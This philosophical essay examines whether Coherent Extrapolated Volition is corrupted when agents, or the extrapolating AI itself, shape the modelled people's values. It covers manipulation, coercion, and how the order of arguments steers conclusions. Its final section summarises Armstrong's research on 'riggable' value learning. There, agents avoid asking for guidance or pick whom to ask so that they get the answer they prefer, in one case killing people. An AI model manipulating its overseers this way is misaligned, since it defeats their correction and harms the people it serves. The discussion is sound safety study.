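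Mele explains this by saying that the implant bypassed the victim's capacities for control over her mental life, such as the capacity to assess values critically. This rules out much less than a ban on all shaping would. A friend who argues with Fred about hatred shapes him through those capacities. Not every bypass matters, either. In another of Mele's examples, Carl has resolved to give up snacks for six months, and a manipulator flashes hidden messages at him that cause about one resistible urge a day. Carl gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for those snacks depends on whether the urges came from the manipulator or arose normally.

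These cases are good evidence that history matters, but they test people's judgements only about the moment Beth wakes. Suppose she lives happily with her new values for thirty years, learns what the dean did, is angry with him, and still decides to go on as she is. It is then much less clear that the values aren't hers. Wieland mentions the philosopher Donald Bruckner's distinction between acquiring a preference autonomously and retaining it autonomously. On Bruckner's view, a preference becomes a person's own once she retains it after reflection. An extrapolation covers decades, so she would usually have time for this. But the brainwashers also erased whatever Beth would have used to object. If a shaper only adds a value, the person can still question it using her old ones, but a shaper who removes the competing values has partly decided how her later reflection will go.

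### Why single out agents?

Causes that nobody intends can also change a person's values. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her in the same way. If Sally's new values are not her own, Natalie's surely aren't either, even though nobody manipulated Natalie. More ordinary causes do the same thing slowly. For example, a child who grows up in a famine may hoard food all her life. As Whittingham points out in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, everything we do has origins outside our control, so an outside origin can't be what makes an action non-autonomous. Some philosophers go further, holding that change from outside deserves no more suspicion than change from within. Yudkowsky admits that a bird chirping at the programmers' window may alter the destiny of the species. It would look arbitrary to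 ban a kind mentor's influence while allowing influences like these.

One reply comes from a 2003 paper by Gideon Yaffe, which De Marco and Cyr discuss. Yaffe imagines a man whose captor has kept him in a dark room since early childhood to make him too docile ever to rebel against a certain monarch. A second man grows up in the same conditions by bad luck. If the first man began to grow rebellious, his captor would notice and correct it, whereas the second man would just become less docile. So an agent with a plan leaves its victim fewer possible lives than a cause with no plan does.

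This difference matters for CEV because the method relies on more knowledge and more time to correct a bad start. A modelled person who hoards food because of a famine may well relax after thirty years of plenty. But if someone in the model wants her to hoard, he can answer each new fact with a new warning, and she may be no less afraid after thirty years.

De Marco and Cyr don't think such tracking explains every case. Sally's psychologists could all die right after the operation, and she would seem no freer. Watching someone is also not enough to remove their responsibility for a decision. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a neuroscientist stands ready to force a man's choice but never has to, and the man seems responsible for what he decides. Yaffe also allows that something could track a person without intending anything, so his reply covers some machines as well as agents. It doesn't cover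 agents who are too weak to correct anyone.

In another of Mele's stories, a goddess, Diana, creates a zygote in a deterministic world, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will perform a particular act thirty years later. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, but his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people will think Ernie less responsible than Bernie. De Marco and Cyr note that bypassing can't explain this, because Diana did not bypass any capacity of Ernie's to acquire or change his attitudes. If Ernie really is less responsible, the reason must be that somebody planned him. But not everyone agrees that he is, and the case is far from ordinary experience, so it only weakly supports a rule about agents.

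A better reason to single out agents, largely separate from ownership, is that they can have a motive to shape the people being modelled. One of Yudkowsky's aims is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the first extrapolation procedure. He jokes that he would pick the program's random seeds with dice and then auction the dice, since there isn't much point in fighting over chance. If shaping the modelled people changed what the AI did, everyone with strong views would have a motive to shape them first. Storms have no motive and don't get better at shaping people with practice. Their effects on billions of people would also tend to push in different directions, whereas a campaign pushes everyone the same way.

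### Akhlaghi's right to self-making

Another answer is that shaping by a person, unlike shaping by a storm, can violate someone's rights. In a 2022 paper, the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues for a moral right to make one's own transformative choices. The term comes from L. A. Paul, who calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not learn any other way and may change what she cares about. The standard example is having a child.

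Akhlaghi discusses a man whose friend plans to leave a lucrative job to become a schoolteacher, someone whose brother wants to become a parent, and Jack, who tries to talk Jill out of accepting a full scholarship to college. He thinks that each of them should not interfere unless the chooser asks for advice. In his view, they can't justify interfering as being for the chooser's own good, because nobody can tell in advance what the new life will be like for the person the chooser becomes. He grounds the chooser's right against interference in the value of "autonomous self-making", which he considers crucial to our seeing ourselves as ourselves.

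Much of what happens to the modelled Fred is transformative in this sense. A rule based on Akhlaghi's right would let others advise Fred only when he asked, which is roughly the authorisation version of the ban. It would also explain why the mentor who helped the timid woman did nothing wrong.

Akhlaghi's argument applies imperfectly to a superintelligence. A superintelligence might predict quite well what Jill would think of college after four years there, so ignorance would give it no reason to hold back, and the case for restraint would rest entirely on the value of self-making. Akhlaghi allows that other considerations can outweigh the right, so it isn't a side-constraint in Nozick's sense. His examples also make restraint look easier than it is, because most readers approve of teaching, parenthood and college. If Jill were about to join a cult that forbids its members to leave, few people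 would approve of Jack waiting until she asked.

### Whether an extrapolation can install values

An extrapolation can install values in the woman even though the AI only predicts. CEV models her under better conditions rather than forecasting her actual future, and somebody has to decide which people and pressures those conditions include. That a propagandist really would have won her over doesn't settle whether he belongs in the model. If the model includes other people who want things from her, some of them will try to change her.

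Yudkowsky proposes several safeguards that might catch an installed value. The AI may decide that some social influences are not worth extrapolating, and it is more cautious about acting on a want when people's volitions are muddled or spread out. An installed value can get past both safeguards because a competent shaper leaves someone with firm and consistent opinions. The most promising safeguard is that a volition should include only the desires the person would want it to include. Yudkowsky says the AI should ask this about Fred's desires before it asks what Fred's extrapolated volition wants. But a desire that a mentor will plant ten years into the model does not exist yet at that point. The AI could repeat the question at every stage, but the Fred who answers it may already have been under the mentor's influence for years.

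So the premise seems true of any extrapolation that includes other people, although nobody knows how often their influence would survive decades of learning. But it doesn't follow that the system must keep outside agents away from the modelled person. A court can throw out a confession that the police obtained by threats, even if it couldn't have prevented the threats. Similarly, the AI could let the extrapolation run, find out which wants somebody had installed, and leave those out. The argument from ownership gives more support to a rule about which results count than to one about what may happen during the extrapolation.

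It also barely applies to constraint. The prisoner's resulting values do not express the warden's aims, because the warden had no aims for those values. Christman notes that hypnosis and subliminal messages make people prefer to do things, rather than preventing them from doing things. Anyone who wants to forbid the warden's interference needs another argument, perhaps that a person's volition is poor evidence of what she wants if she never encountered the alternatives.

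### Values that coercion has already formed

If a value has no claim when somebody plants it inside the model, it is hard to see why it should have one merely because somebody planted it before the AI was switched on. A woman might grow up in a closed community whose elders beat into her the belief that women should not make decisions. Wieland describes communities that shape every part of a person's self-conception and offer her no alternatives, so that she may not think of herself as oppressed. Yudkowsky starts every extrapolation from the person as she is now, so this woman's extrapolation would start from the person her elders shaped.

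The AI cannot remove everything that came from other people, because there is no finished earlier self underneath the upbringing. It would have to go back to the person as an infant, and Yudkowsky doubts that an infant's own psychology determines that it will become an ordinary human adult. An infant extrapolated on its own might not even want what the rest of us would call a rescue.

A more limited rule would remove only values with a coercive history. Hyun defines authentic values as ones whose causal history is free of coercion and manipulation. The rule works well for the woman's belief about decisions, but badly for a man who prizes honesty above almost everything because his father beat him for lying forty years earlier. He may condemn the beatings and still be appalled that an AI would remove what he learned from them. Any sensible rule has to let people keep some of the good values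 they acquired through coercion or manipulation.

Another test is whether the coercion damaged her. Taylor describes Sarah Buss's account, on which a person does not act autonomously when the decisive influence on her intentions is a symptom or element of human malfunctioning, even if she has thought carefully and warmly approves. An AI could use this account to discount choices that came from terror, even if the frightened person defended them. It wouldn't have to rely on her endorsement, which the elders may have produced. Taylor thinks the account needs a further theory of how autonomy develops, and takes one from Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers.

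But then someone has to decide what counts as a malfunctioning human being. Christman objects to outside standards of rationality because they separate autonomy from the judgements of real people. Yudkowsky has a related worry that programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into the search for leaders would be taking over the world by proxy. He suggests that they follow whatever advice they would want terrorists to follow if the terrorists were building the AI. If terrorists decided which upbringings were corrupting, they would probably consider a liberal education one of the worst.

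The remaining option is to use the woman's own standard, by having the AI show her how she came by her belief and see whether she keeps it. Robert Young proposed a test of this kind in 1980, but Christman objects that conditioning can be strong enough to persist even after a person learns where it came from. His own test is whether she would have resisted at the time, but a child who has never known anything else may have had no basis for resisting. Both tests are therefore least reliable for the people most affected by coercion.

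The most defensible course is probably to give the modelled woman what the coercion withheld and leave her values alone. She would get the education she missed, safety from the elders, time, and the company of women who make decisions and of women who have chosen not to. Wieland similarly recommends giving real people conditions in which they can flourish as agents. Whoever picks the modelled woman's company would still have some influence over what she comes to think, but she would have a chance to reject both the elders' view and the designers'.

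Some people would go on deferring even then. If the AI left the belief out of such a woman's volition, it would overrule her on a question she had finally been able to consider, but keeping it might give the elders' views extra weight. Yudkowsky's rule that steering people takes more agreement than preventing something suggests a partial answer. The AI could respect her wish to leave her own decisions to others without treating that wish as a reason to raise other people's daughters the same way.

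## People do not develop without being shaped by others

The woman from the closed community needed more influence from other people, which makes it harder to argue that outside agents should be kept away from the modelled person.

### Fifty years in a padded cell

Accuracy is the weaker of Yudkowsky's two reasons for not leaving the modelled Fred in a padded cell, because CEV deliberately departs from Fred's likely future. The real Fred will not get fifty extra years to think, and a designer who adds those years to the model could also remove his neighbours from it.

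The better reason is that other people make us kinder. Suppose the modelled Fred, who hates Steve, spends his fifty years alone with a good library. He can read that hatred never justifies killing, but he already believes that. He will miss most of what usually weakens hatred, such as needing Steve's help with a boat or hearing a friend he respects call him unfair. He might even get worse, since nobody will be there to interrupt him when he goes over an old grievance.

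Whole societies seem to learn in the same way. Yudkowsky thinks that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and it chills him how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. He wants the AI to extrapolate this growth far enough to discover which of our ordinary practices will one day look like slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. But segregation on the buses ended after campaigners sued, boycotted and marched, partly to change what other people would tolerate, and not because each white passenger thought about it alone for longer. The no-steering version of the ban would exclude these campaigners, along with the propagandist, because they shaped other people's views. The independence version could admit them, provided that their opponents would not have won the public over instead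 by campaigning just as hard while everyone went on learning.

A defender of isolation can point out that Fred has already spent a lifetime among other people. He keeps his language, his memories of his friends and whatever they taught him. This is a fair answer for short extrapolations. Nobody needs company to learn which box holds the diamond, or to spend a week finding a better way to reach a banana. The answer becomes less convincing as the extrapolation gets longer, and Fred would need a great many years to work through his question about the code of an AI.

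The defender could also send Fred books, but many authors wrote to change their readers, so outside agents would still be acting on him. If the defender leaves out everything written to persuade, Fred loses the abolitionists and most of moral philosophy.

Her best reply is that company also makes people worse. Feuds, mobs and fashions spread from person to person as easily as kindness does. So the padded cell example is a good reason to give the modelled Fred neighbours, but not to give him a propagandist. The no-steering version already allows neighbours, who will mostly change him without meaning to.

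### Starting from an infant

Yudkowsky also gives the example of infants, who lack even the character that an adult in a padded cell starts with. He uses it to argue against a rival proposal, in which the AI would extrapolate each individual's volition separately and act on each one instead of looking for agreement. A six-month-old grows into a human adult because of her genes and her parents rather than her own mind. An AI that considered only her mind might therefore turn her into a vastly more intelligent infant, of a kind nobody has ever met.

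A comment under *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that an extrapolation starting from a baby or an animal probably leaves most of the important details open, so whoever does the extrapolating has to fill them in. Isolating an infant from aunts and teachers would then defeat its own purpose, because it would leave her future to the programmers, who are also outside agents.

Yudkowsky treats the question as open. He imagines a thirty-second century used to far stranger minds than these super-infants and asks who we are to judge them. But to him, wrenching infants off their course to humanness "seems like following philosophy off a cliff". He says that even if he thought otherwise, he would be afraid of making a mistake.

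The no-steering and authorisation versions work little better for a literal infant, because parents deliberately teach their children to share and tell the truth, and a baby cannot agree to this. The independence version works better than one might expect. Parents' tastes may decide whether a child grows up devout or fond of boats, but almost any parents will raise a child who talks, forms attachments and knows what a promise is. If a designer applied the independence condition only to broad features like these, it would allow the upbringing that produces them.

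One repair is to exempt childhood from the ban. Yudkowsky suggests that humankind might settle on a range of acceptable starting minds and require everyone outside it to grow into it first, much as a six-year-old would have to reach eighteen before deciding where to go from there. The ban could begin at that point. Cultures would disagree about how to define the range, but countries already set an age of majority and manage tolerably well. Yudkowsky mentions people with Alzheimer's disease alongside infants, though their case seems easier because, unlike infants, they had earlier views about their lives that the AI could start from.

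### Why Yudkowsky gave up "protected memory"

Yudkowsky once held a "protected memory" view of living people, which was close to isolation. The name comes from computing, where an operating system stops one program from writing into another's memory. He explains why he gave up this view in an exchange with Christian Rovner, who worries that CEV could coerce individuals and decides during the exchange that he himself must be a pure libertarian.

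He offers little argument for the change beyond the point that much of human nature depends on people affecting each other without consent. For example, nobody consents to a friend's bad mood or to a stranger falling in love with them. In his discussion of infants, he suggests that if other people can affect you without your permission, you have to pay some attention to how they are all turning out, because the majority might one day harm you. He thinks this may not be a bad thing compared with letting everyone withdraw from others without fear.

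Yudkowsky also prefers, out of caution, to start from humanity's collective volition, because this lets people decide later to leave every individual alone. A process that starts from separate individuals has no way to revise the rules that separate them, so any mistake in those rules is permanent. He admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, even if he does so out of caution.

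These objections apply to forbidding effects in general, and most effects are not shaping. The friend in a bad mood, for example, isn't trying to give anyone new values. Someone who abandons protected memory can still hold that people should not set out to choose one another's values without asking, and the authorisation version requires only that. Yudkowsky's change of mind therefore counts strongly against isolation but hardly at all against authorisation. He also doesn't think the decision is his to make. A majority of extrapolated people might fear one another enough to rule out even the smallest effect.

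### Judging the change or its source

Some philosophers deny that influence from other people deserves special suspicion. They think that when someone's values change, we should ask whether the change is good, without worrying much about whether it began with her or with someone else.

One reason for this view is that nobody can reliably tell a person's own wishes from those she got from others. Jill, whom Jack tried to talk out of accepting her scholarship, seems to want college for her own reasons, but she probably picked up the wish from parents, teachers or films before she was old enough to notice. Her deepest values may simply be the ones she absorbed first.

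Friends also shape people. Adults need a few people to like and understand them, and since they aren't entitled to this, they adjust to their friends. A man may be dry and sceptical with one friend and silly with another, and over the years both manners become part of him. Neither friend planned this, and he could have prevented it only by having no friends.

Thomas Hill's 1973 example of the Deferential Wife, which he used to illustrate servility, also shows that people need others in order to develop. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves house for his job and hardly forms any interests of her own. Her problem is that she has almost no friends and the one person who influences her is bad for her, rather than that she is too open to influence. The consciousness-raising groups that many wives joined in the 1970s would probably have helped her more than a resolution to rely on herself.

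Judging the change itself works well on the earlier cases. Hating everyone in a valley because of a few crimes is bad whoever caused the hatred, so we can condemn it without a theory of outside agents. The timid woman gained courage, which is good, and perhaps also her mentor's contempt for caution, which isn't. We can welcome her courage while regretting the contempt, but the no-steering version can't separate them because it forbids the mentor's help altogether.

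In CEV, the AI would have to judge which influences are good. A mother who wonders whether her son's new friend is a good influence answers from her own values. The AI is not supposed to have a finished set of values yet, since it runs the extrapolation to find out what people would value. If the programmers gave it a list of good and bad changes to enforce, the result would largely repeat the list. Checking where a change came from is cruder than judging whether the change is good, but it takes much less moral knowledge. The AI doesn't need to know how people ought to feel about their neighbours to establish that a propagandist left out every kind thing those neighbours did.

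Suppose a second propagandist tells the woman only true stories about kindness in the next valley, until she adores everyone who lives there. Her affection is no better evidence than her hatred was of what she would have thought of her neighbours without the propaganda, though anyone who judges influence by its results would probably allow it. The ban treats both propagandists alike, which seems right if the purpose is to find out her volition.

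The argument from friendship also damages some versions less than others. Friends mostly change each other without a plan, so the no-steering and authorisation versions allow nearly all of this influence. A strict independence version does not, because the man would have become someone else with different friends. This is a good reason to restrict that version to broad features, as with infants. Friendship is a poor model for mass persuasion, because friends each have some say in what the other becomes, whereas a preacher who addresses a million modelled people changes them far more than they change him.

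### Learning to value something with help

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes good influence more precisely in *Aspiration* (2018), a book about how people come to value things they do not value yet. A student might sign up for a course in classical music and find most of it dull, but suspect that there is something in it she can't yet hear. Callard calls her reason for listening "proleptic", meaning that the student acts on a partial grasp of a value and knows that it is partial. A teacher can choose the pieces, tell her what to listen for and correct her mistakes, but cannot do the learning for her. If she comes to love the music, Callard counts this as her own achievement, even though she could hardly have managed it alone.

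The timid woman fits this description closely. She has a dim idea of courage and wants to understand it better. Her colleague picks the frightening things, but she does them herself. Isolation and no-steering both exclude him, and so exclude one of the ordinary ways adults improve. The propagandist's listener, by contrast, isn't working towards anything and doesn't know what is happening to her.

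Callard's account also gives a reason to distinguish the hypnotist's client from the timid woman, although both agreed to let someone change them. The client did none of the work of changing, which is a reason to regard the woman's courage as more her own than the client's politics are the client's. Fred does well by this standard, because his hope of becoming someone who hates nobody is an aspiration in Callard's sense, and the AI extrapolates from something he already half wants.

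A defender of the ban can accept most of this. Callard describes help that serves a person's own effort to change, and a person who makes such an effort will often have asked for the help. Her account therefore supports replacing the stricter versions of the ban with the authorisation version more than it supports dropping the ban. Effort by itself is also a weak safeguard. A recruit to a cult may fast, study and struggle with his doubts for years, under a teacher who decided at the outset what he would conclude. His progress may feel to him much as the music student's feels to her. One difference is that she can discover that she still dislikes Brahms and drop the course. An AI could test for this by modelling a branch in which the pupil loses interest and checking whether the teacher lets the pupil leave.

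### People who might reflect badly

Some people may need help they would never seek. If decades of undisturbed reflection would leave a cruel man as cruel as before, it seems perverse to forbid anyone to guide him.

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, habryka argues that such people are rare, even among dictators. On this view, much of what looks like evil in a ruler comes from his position, because a man who depends on a small circle of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals whatever he would prefer. The struggle for power selects mainly for competence, and the winners still have friends, people they love and an ordinary sense of beauty. If they didn't need to hold on to power and had unlimited time to learn, most of them would probably want a world full of flourishing people. But habryka sets a low standard, asking only whether Putin's extrapolated values would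 be better than an empty universe or the values of an AI or another mammal, and would rather have a wider range of people represented.

If this is right, pressure from other people made the ruler worse, and he improves when it stops. That would support the ban on outside agents shaping him. It would be a reason to keep rivals and courtiers away from the modelled ruler, and he would hardly need a guide.

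Several readers disagree. Thane Ruthenis replies that plenty of people enjoy dominating others for its own sake. A zealot who wants sinners in hell might also still want that after he stopped believing in God, because it had become his idea of justice. Another commenter describes a man who hates Bob and realises that if he softened, Bob would suffer less, so he takes care to reflect only in ways that preserve his hatred. habryka thinks this looks more like a dysfunctional loop than something people would endorse. That may be right, but the man avoids the reflection that would show him this.

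The same commenter observes that Stalin and the Kim dynasty became more brutal once the checks on their power were gone. This is the closest the dispute comes to historical evidence, but the comparison is weak. A dictator without checks still has enemies to fear and usually lives among people who are afraid to contradict him, so his situation is not much like fifty years of learning without pressure.

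*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, takes the opposite side in its title. A commenter on the post guesses that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy even when under no pressure. The commenter also doubts that many people would lock in their current values so that they could never change their minds. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, worries most about fanatical ideologies and malevolent traits such as psychopathy and sadism. He hopes that a better understanding of what makes hearts bad might show us how to make them good. Nobody has measured how people like this would reflect. The 1 per cent guess is compatible with habryka's optimism about most people, since the other 99 per cent could still reflect well.

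Zach Stein-Perlman disagrees with habryka and doubts that Putin would reflect much at all. Another critic notes that Putin could become cleverer and better informed without ever examining his values. These are serious worries about a ruler who directs his own improvement, but they matter less for the 2004 procedure, which does not depend on Fred choosing to reflect.

The harder case is a man who examines his cruelty with all the facts in front of him and still wants to keep it. A guide could make him kind only by giving him concerns that he lacks and does not want. Fred hoped to stop hating, so the AI could work from that hope. If this man has no such hope, any resulting kindness would come from the guide, and the AI might as well have consulted the guide directly. The AI can still conclude that he really does want to torment people and decline to help him. Yudkowsky says there are things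 he would refuse to help people get even if their volitions agreed on them, and he thinks a CEV could properly refuse as well.

It is also unclear who would choose the guide. The man himself might well pick a flatterer. If the programmers picked, they would be taking over the world by proxy, as Yudkowsky puts it. If extrapolated people voted, a selfish majority could appoint tutors for a generous minority and make sure that it grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky replies to people who would put the wisest in charge that even our best may not be good enough. They would then need further extrapolation themselves, so one may as well extrapolate everyone. Similarly, a guide who isn't yet wise enough to guide a cruel man needs a guide of his own.

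Yudkowsky relies instead on the influence of other people. He takes seriously the possibility that only a fifth of people are nice or would become so, and he thinks social influence is one of the forces that might improve the rest. He also expects kind wishes to reinforce one another and hatreds to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everybody well. On this approach, the cruel man would spend his modelled decades among people who can answer back, including some he has hurt, and nobody would be assigned to reform him.

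The no-steering version permits most of that, but it would forbid the victims of a man who enjoys cruelty from trying to change him, as they may well do. The authorisation version would let them try only if he agreed to listen, and he has good reason to refuse. Hearing them out might not change him. But if he can refuse to hear them, the AI will never find out whether he would still be cruel afterwards, which it needs to know to work out his volition.

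## The extrapolating system as the outside agent

The cruel man can refuse to meet his victims only if the model includes an offer to meet them, and the AI decides whether it does. The AI has the same power over everyone else it extrapolates, including people who seem to need only a few facts.

### Someone has to set the syllabus

Fred needs years of schooling before he can say what the code of an AI should look like, and somebody has to plan the course. The clause "knew more" looks neutral in the example of the boxes because only one fact is missing there. Arbital's version of CEV supposes that people know everything the AI knows, which seems to remove the need to select facts, but somebody still has to choose their order because Fred can take in only so much at a time. If the AI enlarged his mind until he could take in everything at once, it would have to choose how to enlarge it.

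An invented example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose a woman is torn between liberty and equality. Let w be the weight she gives to liberty, with the rest going to equality, and let it start at 0.5. The AI has four sound arguments to show her, two for liberty (L) and two for equality (E). Each L argument moves w towards 1, and each E argument moves it towards 0:

L: w becomes w + k(1 − w)

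E: w becomes w − kw

The gap is the distance between w and the end an argument points to, so it is 1 − w for an L argument and w for an E argument. If the gap is at most 0.5, k is 0.5. If the gap is larger, k is 0.1, because she is slower to accept an argument that goes against her present leaning.

| Order | After one argument | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEEL | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
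| LLEE | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| EELL | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| ELLE | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The two remaining orders, LELE and ELEL, end at 0.75 and 0.25. She hears the same four arguments every time, yet the first one determines which side she ends up on. The last one matters too, since LEEL leaves her keener on liberty than LLEE does. An AI could steer her toward liberty, without lying or leaving anything out, by opening and closing with arguments for it and putting the others in the middle.

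More learning doesn't necessarily help either. If the arguments keep alternating forever, w ends up moving between 0.82 and 0.91 if the first was for liberty, or between 0.09 and 0.18 if it was for equality. A long education also gives the AI more chances to intervene. For a woman whose first argument was for liberty, four arguments for equality in a row would lower w from 0.75 to 0.49, and a fifth would halve it.

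These numbers are not evidence about real people, because the rule was built to make order matter. In *Framing as Path-Dependence*, Gold and List (2002) work out more generally when order matters. They imagine someone who considers propositions one at a time. She accepts whatever follows from those she has already accepted, and relies on her first inclination only when neither a proposition nor its negation follows. Gold and List prove that, under certain conditions, the order can change her decision if and only if her initial inclinations were inconsistent, perhaps without her noticing. For example, she may be inclined to think that people may keep what they earn, and that if so, it is wrong to tax them to feed strangers. She may also be inclined to think that nobody should starve while others have food to spare, and that if so, the tax is right. Her decision about the tax then depends on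 which pair she considers first.

So an AI could safely teach a perfectly consistent person of this kind in any order. But Yudkowsky assumes that every human is inconsistent under reflection, and people need extrapolating partly because of this inconsistency. The order of teaching is therefore likely to matter most on the questions where the AI's help would be most useful.

There is some evidence that real people's choices depend on how the options are described. Gold and List discuss a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that would kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with the same average result, 72 per cent took the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble. Gold and List suggest that a description brings some propositions to mind before others.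 That explanation is possible, but the experiment did not test order directly, and its subjects did not have the fifty years to reflect that a modelled person might have. A modelled person could also revise what she accepted earlier, which the rule in Gold and List's model does not allow.

### A fixed order, an average, or no answer

The designers could fix one order for everybody before the AI examines anyone, for instance by the date each argument first appeared. The AI then couldn't tailor the course to Fred. But whoever fixed the order might still decide the outcome, and a shared order also produces agreement. If a million undecided people all go through LEEL, they all end at 0.80, and the AI will find strong coherence in favour of liberty that came entirely from the order of the arguments.

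Averaging over all six orders gives 0.5, but the woman doesn't end up anywhere near 0.5 in any of them, so the average describes somebody she would never become. The average also depends on how one counts arguments. If someone split each argument for liberty into two shorter ones, the share of orders that begin with liberty would rise from a half to two thirds. And a plain average gives absurd courses, such as those that teach calculus before arithmetic, as much weight as sensible ones.

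Treating the variation as spread fits CEV best, because Yudkowsky already describes working things out both ways and leaving options open where the results disagree. The AI would find that the woman's weight on liberty could end anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80 and leave that choice to her, while still acting on anything she wants in all six orders. Arbital illustrates the same policy with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could work out what she would ask for once she learned that her preferences were circular. If that varied wildly with how the AI explained it, the AI could do something simpler, such as letting her pick her own topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

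Spread across orders can also be used to test for steering. If the AI proposes to teach Fred in one order, somebody can check the results of several orders that the AI did not choose. If the result changes, the choice of order partly determined it. But the test misses any choice that all the runs share, such as including these four arguments and leaving out a fifth.

Measuring the spread between runs also misses a trap that the person falls into in every run. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a LessWrong post, notes that moral reflection stops when the resulting morality gives the person no reason to change it, which shows only that it meets its own standards. Someone who finds it hard to balance two values can make her task much easier by dropping one of them, and she is unlikely to pick it up again. She may also explore a possible future and come to like it so much that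 she drops her objections to it. If she encounters that future whatever the order, all the runs will agree and the spread will be zero.

Declining to act also has a drawback. Yudkowsky accepts that CEV would fail as a solution if there were enough spread, since nobody could then say what humanity wanted, even as emergency help. This creates a temptation to keep trying different orders until one gives a clearer answer. He would let the procedure try one alternative "order of evaluation" if the first produced no agreement, but if the second produced none either, the procedure would have to fail. He means the order of the procedure's own steps, but his caution applies to syllabuses as well. Any of the six orders would bring a crowd of identical, undecided people into perfect agreement, so a search for agreement would stop at the first order it tried.

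### Brandt's rules and two objections

If the AI has to teach people, perhaps it can at least avoid influencing them in other ways. The American moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed rules for this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, vividly and at an appropriate time. The process may not rely on anyone's prestige, evaluative language, outside reward or punishment, or artificially induced moods such as relaxation. A therapist could keep reminding a man who fears dogs how seldom they bite, but could not call his fear silly, pay him to stroke a dog or hypnotise him.

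These rules would prevent a good deal of shaping. A preacher could not use his standing to persuade, and a propagandist could not leave out relevant information. But the rules do not specify the order in which information is presented, and "vividly" and "at an appropriate time" both leave room for steering. If the AI shows Fred scenes from Steve's unhappy childhood on a calm evening, and mentions the people Steve has hurt while Fred is busy with his boat, Fred may well come to pity Steve, whereas the reverse may make him hate Steve more.

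The ban on evaluative language would also rule out influences that CEV needs. A friend who calls Fred unfair uses evaluative language, and so does anyone who tells him that hatred is never a reason to kill. Brandt's rules suit the clause "knew more" reasonably well, but they would exclude most of what "grown up farther together" adds.

Brandt's theory is a full-information account, like the ideal advisor theories that CEV resembles. David Sobel criticized such accounts in a 1994 article, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. To compare the lives open to her, a person would have to know what each was like, and for some lives a description may not be enough. She could try them in turn, but the earlier lives would change how she experienced the later ones. A woman who has already spent years in a big city cannot find out what it is like to live in a remote village and know nothing else.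 The AI could wipe her memory between lives and restore all the memories at the end, but Sobel sees no good reason to trust the verdict of somebody who has just recovered the memories of so many lives at once.

He also worries that the idealised person might see her former life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and want it to end. A reader commenting on Arbital's article suggests giving her only knowledge and skills that she could have acquired herself with enough time and resources. She would then see her former self as misinformed rather than hopeless. This seems sensible, but it gives up the idea that she should know everything the AI knows, so the AI again has to decide what to leave out.

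In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objects that there is no neutral way to be fully informed, because how a fact strikes someone depends on her temperament, her imagination and what she already cares about. If she lacks the capacities to appreciate everything, the AI must give her new ones, and in doing so it chooses what sort of person will appreciate the facts. Rosati asks why the original person should treat this other person's preferences as having authority over her.

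The liberty example illustrates her point. Suppose the AI decides that the woman's resistance to opposing arguments is a bias and cures it, so that every argument moves her half of the gap. LLEE now takes her to 0.22 instead of 0.71, and EELL to 0.78 instead of 0.29. The cure reverses the result of both syllabuses because the latest arguments now count for most, even though it looks like an improvement in her thinking. An AI that could choose both the syllabus and the cure would have even more control over her.

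### Why a system might want to steer

In the cases so far, the AI may have steered people unintentionally. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, studied agents that do it on purpose because they act on their values while still learning them. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that assigns a 50% chance to baking cakes being right and a 50% chance to killing people being right. It can bake one cake or kill three people. It can also ask for guidance first, and it has worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. It avoids asking because killing three people, with a 50% chance that killing is right, gives it an expected score of 1.5.

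An agent with the opposite incentive would badly want to ask. Armstrong lists ways it might get the answer it wants, such as picking whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, using ambiguous words or choosing a leading example. An AI that extrapolates a person can do all of this to its model of that person.

To rule this out, Armstrong proposes a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action may change the probability that the agent expects to later assign to any given set of values being correct. The agent can still learn a great deal, as long as it can't predict in which direction its views will shift. He finds that this condition is not enough. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, and expects to hear that the right option is the harder one. Asking leaves the average odds at 50–50 but lowers its expected score from 1.5 to 1,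 so it still avoids asking. The condition must therefore hold given any fact the agent might learn. Armstrong admits that nobody knows how to build such an agent and that the requirement may be too strict. As a rougher alternative, he describes an agent whose score is adjusted whenever its values change, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea with a child who asks a parent which career to follow. Becoming a banker earns 10 points, becoming a doctor earns 1, and the child adopts whichever career the parent names. If the mother will certainly say banker and the father will certainly say doctor, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable.

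They also trained simple programs on a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent on either side. When the mother would say "banker" if asked, the program went to ask her, although this gave it no new information. It scored 9.5, when going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the program avoided them and took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own count, but −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it.

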